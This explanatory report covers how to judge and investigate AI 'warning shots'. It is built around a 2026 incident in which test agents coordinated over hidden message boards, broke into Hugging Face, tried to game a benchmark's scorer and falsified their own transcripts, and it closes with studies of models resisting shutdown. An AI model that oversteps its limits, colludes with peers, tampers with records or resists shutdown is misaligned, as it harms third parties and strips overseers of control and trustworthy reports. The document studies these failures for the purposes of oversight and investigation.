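# Judging and responding to AI warning shots and ambiguous incidents

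## What an AI warning shot is, and why people disagree about the label

An AI warning shot is a survivable event in which an AI system does something alarming that gives people reason to expect a much worse event of the same kind. People often disagree about which events qualify. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book on AI as a threat to human survival, told the Associated Press he wanted people to take the episode as "a warning shot to not make them smarter" (*OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Martin Boone, a cybersecurity researcher, thought the test was badly built, and it looked to him like human error. He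 argues in Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian account of security experts' reactions, that an isolated environment should have no physical connection to the internet.

Few facts were available when the argument over the label began. Three days after the disclosure, Booth (2026) noted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the public still did not know how long the agents had run, whether they had worked together or what their prompt was. More facts came out in August, but the disagreement continued. OpenAI adopted the phrase "warning shot" in its report of 26 August and traced the incident to four patterns of misalignment, according to Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI*. In the same article, Cris Thomas of the security firm Semgrep replied that the AI had not rented the servers, designed the experiment or lowered the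 guardrails. On 25 October, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the agents had simply not been under proper restrictions, and he blamed reporters for repeating the industry's story about its own power.

Even people who agreed to call the event a warning shot disagreed about what it warned of. Soares took it as a warning about building smarter systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) presented it as a warning to hospitals, utilities and banks, because experts expected freely downloadable models to be capable of similar attacks within months. That second warning would hold even if OpenAI's agents had done exactly what the testers asked. Much of the July argument was between people who had different dangers in mind.

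### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

Some plainer terms help because they describe an event without making a forecast. An agent is an AI model with tools and a task that it carries out over many steps. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or broke the limits set for it. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident, or a worse one, but did not. An incident is ambiguous when competent observers can explain it in more than one way on the evidence available, as they could in July.

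Rival explanations for an incident include misalignment, a dangerous capability and a misconfiguration. Misalignment is a system's tendency to pursue ends, or use means, that its developers and users did not intend. Fortune (2026) describes it as a model autonomously choosing actions that its user does not intend or desire. A single act can fit that description, but it may be a fluke, and establishing a tendency takes more evidence. A dangerous capability is an ability that would permit severe harm if used, whether or not the system is disposed to use it. A misconfiguration is a human error in setting up a test or deployment, such as an unintended internet connection.

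None of these rules out the others. Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, made alarming threats to users that it had no means of carrying out. A model that hacks expertly, but only when asked, has the capability without the alarming behaviour. An agent may also use access that someone left open by mistake to enter a system where nobody wanted it.

The US government now has its own definition. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the government's standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it on 16 October 2026 in a list of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing agents. They write "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order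 requires this usage. "SI" therefore implies nothing about how intelligent a given system is.

According to a legal summary in the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. These measures may be explicit or implicit, so an agent can violate one that nobody wrote down. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

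The key word is "uninstructed". According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies use it to mean that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. They therefore treat an action as instructed, and not as a control incident, if the agent was obeying text planted by an outsider (a prompt injection) or responding to a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that someone deliberately built into the model (a backdoor).

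The exclusion is sensible because an attack on an AI system is a familiar security problem with an outside culprit, and leaving adversaries out keeps attention on whether the agent departed from its mandate by itself. NIST had already separated the two cases in slides from May 2026, which distinguished AI as the object of an incident from AI as its subject. But in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot, since a company harmed by an agent suffers the same damage whoever gave the order. The exclusion also makes the definition hard to apply early on, because investigators have to know why an agent acted before they can say whether the event qualifies, and on the first day they usually don't.

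Under this definition, Boone's complaint about the set-up does not exclude the July event, because the agencies' own examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a weakness that human error introduced. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, raises a more fundamental objection. He told the Associated Press in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that the system did not go rogue but followed the instructions in its prompt. OpenAI had told the models to pursue advanced exploitation by complex routes. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and Cools seems to have the weaker case. The definition covers implicit limits, and an order to attack a test target does not extend to a company that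 has no part in the test.

### Warning shots, fire alarms and warning signs

"Control incident" describes what an agent did, while calling the event a "warning shot" also makes a claim about the future, and related terms add claims about an audience. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects several of these terms and finds that people use them inconsistently. Under the strictest definition it records, a warning shot is "a global catastrophe" that reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) by making people more worried about later catastrophes. Nothing in 2026 comes close to meeting that definition, so hardly anyone who called the Hugging Face incident a warning shot can have meant it in that sense.

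AI Impacts, following a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses "fire alarm" to mean something that creates common knowledge that action is due and socially acceptable. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. Someone who smells smoke in a crowded room may stay seated for fear of looking foolish. The alarm adds little information about the fire, but it lets that person stand up without embarrassment. An event can therefore be strong evidence of danger and still fail as a fire alarm, if everyone privately recognizes the danger but waits for someone else to act.

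"Warning sign" is the loosest of the three terms, covering any event that raises concern about a category of existential risk, whether or not the event is a catastrophe. But concern can rise without evidence of greater risk. AI Impacts gives the example of the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which hurt nobody and which it rates as having low relevance to genetically modified crops. Opposition to such crops nonetheless rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. The definition at the head of this section is therefore based on a *reason* to expect something worse, rather than on the worry itself.

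Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, also use "warning shot" in a weak and a strong sense. A weak warning shot changes the minds of experts, or perhaps a tenth of current sceptics, while a strong one changes the minds of most sceptics. The strong standard is very high, and some people doubt that anything short of a failed attempt by an AI system to seize power would meet it. COVID-19 may not have met it as a warning about far worse pandemics. A series of smaller events could gradually have the same effect, but a definition that requires a single dramatic event would miss this.

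The Hugging Face incident did not obviously meet the strong standard. The Associated Press described it as a told-you-so moment for researchers who had warned of such things for years, so those researchers had not changed their minds. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, saw a benefit in the same skills because they can also be used for defence. Views did shift somewhat among people who make and study policy. Within a week, a commentary from CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, called the incident a warning shot. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes a change in mood but finds little in the hack that was new. If that is right, something other than new evidence caused the change.

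### The charge of circularity

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks the concept is defective. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024), he wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, a warning shot is not a disaster, so people can always describe it as a minor, easily patched bug that looks sinister only to someone who mistakes software for a person. A weak model's early attempts at manipulation will look clumsy and even endearing, as Sydney's threats did. Someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot is therefore promising only to change his mind once something convinces him. Gwern compares warning shots to the near misses of the Cold War, which some people read as proof that the world came close to nuclear war and others as proof that it was never going to happen.

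He is right about how people use the phrase, but the reasoning is circular only if the standard is left undefined until the event happens. Someone who writes down beforehand what sort of event would count, on what evidence, and what should follow has made a claim that can turn out true or false. Two people who disagree completely about extinction can still settle whether an agent took an uninstructed action that compromised a control.

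A standard fixed in advance can still be a bad one. Booth reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two state laws on large AI developers, require companies to disclose a critical safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Those thresholds aren't circular, but they didn't require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident, and a threshold that only near-disasters can meet gives little warning. No threshold can establish that a small incident points to a larger one. An incident is evidence of a coming catastrophe only to the extent that it was more likely to happen if the danger is real than if it isn't, and someone has to argue that separately.

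### Whether warnings would come at all

For years, people debated whether warning shots would happen at all. The pessimistic argument concerns a deceptive system, which has other aims but behaves well in training and testing so that it stays in use. Such a system would gain nothing from a failed attempt, since its developers would retrain it or switch it off, so it would wait until it could succeed. On this view, a warning shot could occur only within a narrow range of ability, where a system is strong enough to frighten people but weak enough to fail, and development might pass through that range before anyone noticed.

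The other side doubted that AI systems would be so uniform or so patient, and expected careless failures to appear first. Developers build many models and replace them often, and a system that expects to be replaced has a reason to act early, even when its odds are poor. A model may also be very good at one part of a scheme and bad at another, or may misjudge its chances. People embezzle, and get caught, even though most of them are nowhere near able to take over a country.

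People who make this argument often concede that developers will train away the failures they can see, and that the remaining ones may be those that appear only later. In that case, a year without visible incidents would not be reassuring. The US agencies appear to have a related worry, since they advise developers to recover from training incidents in ways that do not make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

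The events of 2026 settle part of this by showing that agents do fail visibly outside the laboratory, in ways that harm third parties but fall well short of catastrophe. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. His own tally is more than 80, though he works for a security vendor and the larger figure is his alone. Either number may be too low. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while", and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, notes in the CNAS commentary that incidents confined to a company's own systems can be kept secret.

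Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the event as a system pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend, which is a fairly open kind of misalignment. A system hiding its aims and biding its time would have produced none of the thirty accounts. The incidents are slight evidence against the idea that today's models are all quietly waiting, because a careful schemer would be unlikely to expose itself over a test score. They are almost no evidence about models that are more capable or have been trained against exactly these failures. One reported detail points the other way. According to Reuters, as cited by CNAS, an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently meant for future versions of itself, on getting free of the company's constraints. CNAS could not tell whether the notes were connected to the Hugging Face attack.

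### Who has to judge

The developer judges first, because it holds the records and can stop the system. It has to decide whether the agent did something that nobody asked for or allowed, and whether it is safe to keep running agents like it. An outside evaluator has to judge whether the evidence supports the developer's account, and can do so only within the access it gets. METR, a research nonprofit, published an independent analysis of the agents' conduct on the same day as OpenAI's report, but Higgins notes that the analysis did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how far the compromise extended. A government needs to know whether the event reveals a danger to people outside the company that the company cannot or will not deal with by itself. It may reasonably conclude that such a danger exists even when the developer has fixed the particular fault.

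That leaves the public with the least information, though it must decide how much of this risk to accept and whom to believe about it. The developer also has reasons not to play an incident down. Thickstun observed that OpenAI was heading for a stock-market listing and that investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful. Cools thought that talk of an AI acting on its own drew some criticism away from the company. Readers of the July disclosure therefore had to consider whether OpenAI was exaggerating its models' abilities, their share of the blame, or both.

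## Establishing what happened

Readers in July could not tell whether OpenAI was exaggerating, because they had no independent sequence of events to compare with its story, and OpenAI was still working one out. The first task after any alarming event is to establish that sequence: which agents did what, in what order, with what access, and who noticed when. Explanations have to wait, because an investigator who starts with "the model went rogue" or "somebody left the door open" will tend to find records that fit. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the forensic study of AI models, describes the work as neutral. It may clear a model of anything worse than a mistake or build a case against it.

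### Preserving the evidence

The most important evidence is the transcript, the record of an agent's inputs, written reasoning (its chain of thought), tool use and outputs, which outsiders rarely see. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that existing incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's chain of thought and browser history. Without those, an investigator can see that an agent entered a system but has little evidence of why.

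Transcripts can also have unintended gaps. The fullest independent account of the July incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Most of the transcripts the investigators received lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because automatic resets of the agents' working environments had erased it. OpenAI could supply approximate start and end times but not the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the action times. They checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved.

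Investigators also need the exact model version and its settings to be preserved. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a "highly-persistent internal model" (HPIM), a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, but with the filters against hacking requests switched off for the test, so rerunning the public version would have meant testing a different system. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated HPIM, encrypted it and restricted its own researchers' access. That was a reasonable way to contain a model that had just attacked another company, and the encrypted model can still be studied later, but the outside investigators couldn't query it.

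The test environment is easy to lose because engineers want to repair it. On 4 July, a week before the attack, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in an internal software repository at OpenAI. A security investigation followed, and on 6 July the company switched to a fresh copy of the repository, erasing every message that agents had left for one another. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date, and for the rest of that period they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. A snapshot of the old system, taken before the repair, would have given them evidence to check.

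The victim's logs are valuable because the developer doesn't control them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The METR investigators relied on Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the break-in, but they could check one important date against both sides' evidence. Hugging Face reported cutting the intruders off on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that point.

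Investigators may be unable to reproduce the event even with a complete set of records. A language model normally chooses each word, or piece of a word, partly at random, so the same model in the same situation can act differently each time, and small differences grow over thousands of steps. The July agents were also reacting to hundreds of other agents, so to replay one faithfully, an investigator would have to give it the same messages with the same timing.

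A failed attempt to reproduce an incident is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. If an agent does something in 1% of runs, the chance that *n* independent reruns all miss it is 0.99 to the power *n*. That chance is still 37% after 100 reruns and falls below 5% only after about 300. For behaviour that appears once in 10,000 runs, it takes about 30,000 reruns to get below 5%.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, day by day

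OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. In each task, an agent must use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of success. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to crack in the intended way, which is an unintended flaw in the test. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

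The table gives the order of events as it stood after the August reports, with the evidence behind each entry.

| Date (2026) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin to use improvised message boards | OpenAI's statements |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the internal software repository | OpenAI's dating; one transcript that METR saw |
| 4–6 July | Outage, security investigation, replacement of the repository | OpenAI's statements |
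| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its tests | OpenAI's statements and transcripts |
| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task sets up the main message board | Transcripts |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | Transcripts |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack and get into Hugging Face's servers | Transcripts, with technical details from both companies |
| 12 July | A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stop at about 01:30 UTC | Transcripts; nobody has explained why |
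| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out those that remain | Hugging Face's statements and transcripts |
| 13–19 July | Agents compromise more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's statements |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Public statement |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI's statements |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | Public statement |

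The dates of 16 and 20 July come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI discovered the break-in nine days after it happened. By then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack, put together a working account of it, disclosed it publicly and, as The Decoder reported, contacted the FBI.

Accounts from late July differ from this one. They dated the start of the incident to 9 July, when the models began to break out of the test environment, and The Decoder described the aim as stealing the test's solutions. They named GPT-5.6 Sol alongside an unreleased prototype but did not mention that the prototype accounted for nearly all of the activity. By the end of August, the incident was reported to have started in June at the latest, involved about 1,200 agents in constant communication, and had a different motive.

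The July accounts were not necessarily dishonest, since stealing the answers is the obvious guess when software breaks into a company that hosts test data. The investigators also had to correct their own understanding. They first thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was a stage of some project, and learned only on their last visit that it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. Their finished report still gives two different start dates for the ExploitGym runs, 7 July and 8 July.

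### What the outside investigators found

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, though almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They told OpenAI that this selection left gaps. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for any agent that had accessed the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates. That brought the total to about 1,300, many of them millions of words long, and the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading.

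They also had the contents of the board itself, so they could estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, which few incident reports can do. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the surviving transcripts captured a little over 90% of it.

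METR reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it quickly. These proportions cover only agents that had already found the board, because OpenAI selected the transcripts on that basis. We therefore can't use them to infer how the tens of thousands of other agents behaved, or to estimate how often such a model would attack a company.

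The report concludes that the agents seemed to want to understand how the test's automated scorer worked more than they wanted the answers, and its reasoning is fairly strong. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had found the flag in an unintended way. Details of how the scorer checked transcripts would therefore have been much more useful to them than stolen answers. Records of other models' runs on Hugging Face might have contained such details.

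OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could apparently have received full marks by submitting the flags they already held.

The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators think they joined because the results would help the group with its cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had rewarded cooperation between agents in some settings, but the investigators couldn't follow that up.

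About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, which showed one action when the agent had taken another. An automated search found 96 such transcripts but is known to have missed some. All the falsifications the investigators saw were small, obvious tests of a method. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or nearer 50% on a looser reading of the same material.

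### An agent's account of itself

Given these findings, investigators cannot safely treat a transcript as a neutral recording. Part of it is closer to the agent's own account, which the agent had some ability to edit. Investigators can still use the transcript, but they have to compare it with records the agent could not access.

An agent's account can be wrong even when it is not deceptive. The agents wrote at length about a check that did not exist. The agent that founded the main board apparently concluded that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, when they had found the messages it left. Someone who read only that agent's transcript would have misunderstood how the incident began.

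Agents may also write one thing privately and another for an audience. During the attack, one agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. Private reasoning is better evidence when the agent doesn't expect anyone to read it. The July agents tried to alter the record of their actions but showed no sign of disguising their reasoning, and seemed to assume that the scorer would ignore it. Their admissions that the attack was out of bounds therefore deserve some weight. Investigators would have to be much more sceptical of a model's chain of thought if the model had learned to expect them to read it.

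According to the report, in the cases the investigators saw, the agents also always wrote that they were tampering to fool the automated scorer, never to fool people. This is only partly reassuring, because it relies on the agents' own account and a falsified record misleads a human reader just as well.

METR found no case of large-scale or well-hidden falsification, and argues that agents capable of it would have left some half-successful attempts behind. The argument is sensible but covers only the period the investigators examined. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that anyone altered the messages, but they cannot rule it out. The practical remedy is to write logs to a place that agents cannot reach while the agents are still running. In an October post, METR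 argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

### Who set the terms

The obvious objection to the August report is that OpenAI decided what its investigators could look at. OpenAI set the dates. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had proposed, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the safeguards, the extent of the breach, the origins of the behaviour in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. It also commented on emphasis and tone.

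Much of this criticism comes from the investigators themselves. They disclose that they took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They also write that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the text notes it.

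The objection is much stronger against what the report leaves out than against what it contains. A company shaping the findings to suit itself would be unlikely to choose a story in which hundreds of its agents knowingly joined an attack and some falsified their records. But the claim that the transcripts were unredacted rests on OpenAI's word, and the investigators got good data because the company chose to invite them back twice. If the developer had been less willing, the version based on 285 hand-picked transcripts might have been the final one.

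On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR proposed a more ambitious process. According to The Decoder, companies would log every incident in which an agent clearly violates their intentions and investigate the most serious down to the root cause, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it in depth. METR had documented 44 such incidents across four companies in a report that May. Investigators would first establish what the agents did, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and how much further they might have gone. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR thought this might take weeks or months, with a narrower inquiry to give the public basic facts sooner.

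The August investigation was that narrower inquiry, as a comparison of access makes clear.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps, and no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
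| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None |

For the deepest investigations, METR also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. These tests would be expensive, but without them or something similar, a claim about what caused an incident is mostly a plausible guess.

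### Wider access since the summer

Independent evaluators' access has improved, more at Anthropic than at OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, but Anthropic can request redactions in limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

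UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, reported that METR is also allowed to tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels. METR is the only one at the top, and those at the bottom, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

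OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

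Critics think this falls well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

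The rules on publication are better than the rules on conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog commentary by thezvi that welcomes the pilot but judges that it breaks Altman's pledge, quotes terms under which OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

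Informal conversations with staff matter because staff know which records exist and where the awkward ones are. These conversations may now be harder to have. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that OpenAI fired three safety researchers this autumn after suspecting them of leaking model designs to an outside researcher. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and fear that the company will use the case to close a channel to outside oversight. Whoever is right, a cautious employee would probably now wait for permission before talking.

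Both arrangements are too new to have produced much. Since the access began, METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. These reviews assess Anthropic's general claims about risk, which METR was already doing before it had the access, and don't investigate a particular incident. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no inquiry into Anthropic's own incidents, but the list also omits the Hugging Face report, so an unlisted inquiry could still exist.

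In an earlier pilot at OpenAI, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing the company's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, which METR described on 22 October. According to The Wall Street Journal, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The assessments announced in November have not yet produced reports. If they began on time, Transluce's six-week assessment will end around the turn of the year and Apollo's four-month assessment will end in March 2027.

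### A checklist for investigators

An investigation of an agent incident should fix these facts before anyone argues about causes:

- When the first departure from the agent's limits took place, which may be weeks before the first harm, and when the activity actually stopped.
- Which model versions took part, with what settings, and which safeguards were on or off.
- What the agents' instructions were, including any that came from other agents.
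- What access each agent was meant to have and what access it had.
- How many agents OpenAI, or whichever developer it is, launched, how many could have joined in, and how many did.
- Everyone the agents affected, including third parties whose systems they used on the way.
- Who noticed, when, and from what evidence.
- Which records are missing or altered, and who or what had the ability to alter them.

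Several signs suggest that an investigation has failed, however thorough its report looks:

- The developer chose the records and nobody measured what the selection left out.
- Engineers repaired or wiped the affected system before copying it.
- The explanation of motive depends on the agent's own words, with no outside record to support it.
- Key dates come from one party, and the victim's logs played no part.
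- The report names a cause in training although nobody outside the company could examine the training data or run the model.
- Readers can't tell whether a redaction removed a trade secret or the evidence for a conclusion.
- Investigators treat a failure to reproduce the behaviour as proof that it was a fluke, without giving the number of attempts.

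## Telling misalignment from misconfiguration, unclear instructions and error

Once investigators know what an agent did, they have to work out why, because the right fix depends on the cause. *Why Did My Model Do That?* (Singh, Kroiz et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that puts a bug into the software its developer uses to monitor it. The bug looks like scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing ends the developer did not intend, but a confused model could also have written it, since language models often make odd mistakes. Clearer documentation might be enough to fix the confusion, whereas a developer whose model was scheming would have to distrust everything else it had written.

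### Six explanations for the same act

Suppose an agent breaks into a company that has nothing to do with its task. Any of these could be part of the explanation:

- The model has a lasting disposition to pursue such ends, or use such means, in many different situations.
- Training rewarded a habit, such as reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend), and the model has kept it.
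- The instructions were unclear, because two of them conflicted or because nobody said what was off limits.
- The model had a false belief about its situation, for instance that the company was part of a simulation.
- Someone misconfigured the test or deployment.
- An outside attacker planted text that directed the agent to do it.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A lasting disposition may have come from a habit learned in training, in which case the first two describe the same fault. A model can also hold a false belief because it is disposed to read evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

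People often stop investigating once they find a misconfiguration. That is reasonable only if the misconfiguration was enough to produce the harm, so that almost any model would have done the same. Suppose instead that the harm required both a misconfiguration, such as a connection left open, and a model willing to misuse it. Investigators then learn very little about the model from finding the open connection, because the engineer would have left it open whichever model was running. They can check which case applies by running other models in the same faulty set-up.

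### What the tests can show

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the premise that behaviour alone cannot establish misalignment. It describes practice investigations of six simulated settings in which models do concerning things. Each investigation began with hypotheses about the cause, and each hypothesis predicts a different result when investigators change one feature of the situation.

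| Test | If the behaviour changes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Resample: run the model many times from the same recorded situation | The original act may have been a rare outcome, though a rare act can still do harm | The model tends to act this way in this situation, and perhaps in others |
| Clarify the instruction | Unclear wording contributed | Unclear wording is a poor explanation, which leaves a disposition or a habit |
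| Alter the signs that the setting is real | The model's belief about its situation affected the act | The belief it stated was not what drove the act |
| Put other model versions in the same set-up | Something about the particular model matters | The set-up, or a training practice the models share, matters more |
| Trace the behaviour to training, then retrain with that part changed | Training produced or sustained it, and the developer can repair it | The cause lies elsewhere, or investigators have not found it |
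| Remove any text an outsider may have planted | The outsider's text was directing the agent | The agent did not need the outsider's direction |

None of these tests is decisive. A model resampled from partway through a record may simply continue bad behaviour that the record already contains. An invented setting can also push a model towards the answer that the experimenter expects, and Singh and Kroiz warn in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) that this can happen in many ways. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* that researchers find concerning behaviour by searching for it, so it is unclear how often it occurs in ordinary use.

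### The dispute over shutdown resistance

A dispute in 2025 was almost entirely about the second test. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism meant to switch them off. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), Palisade gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. It counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

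Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models did not know which order came first, since the user had told them to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it. They work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, and published their experiments as Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar environment and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version:

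- With no guidance about shutdown, the model complied at once in 7% of episodes.
- When the user warned it that a shutdown message might come and told it to comply, the figure was 84%.
- When the user said that the shutdown order took precedence over every other instruction, and explained how to comply, it was 100%.
- It stayed at 100% when the researchers told the model that it would also be wiped and replaced by a newer one.

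The final wording also removed all resistance from o3 and o4-mini, over 500 episodes each. In a control experiment, the shutdown order came only after the model had submitted its answers, so it did not conflict with the task, and all three models complied every time.

The 7% figure overstates Gemini's defiance because the researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to hand in the answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The perfect scores don't rule out occasional failures, since 1,000 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

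Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. A request to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. A further clarification lowered that to 67%. Grok 4's figure fell to 2% only when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and found it less effective than DeepMind's, which the team took as further evidence that small changes in phrasing matter a great deal.

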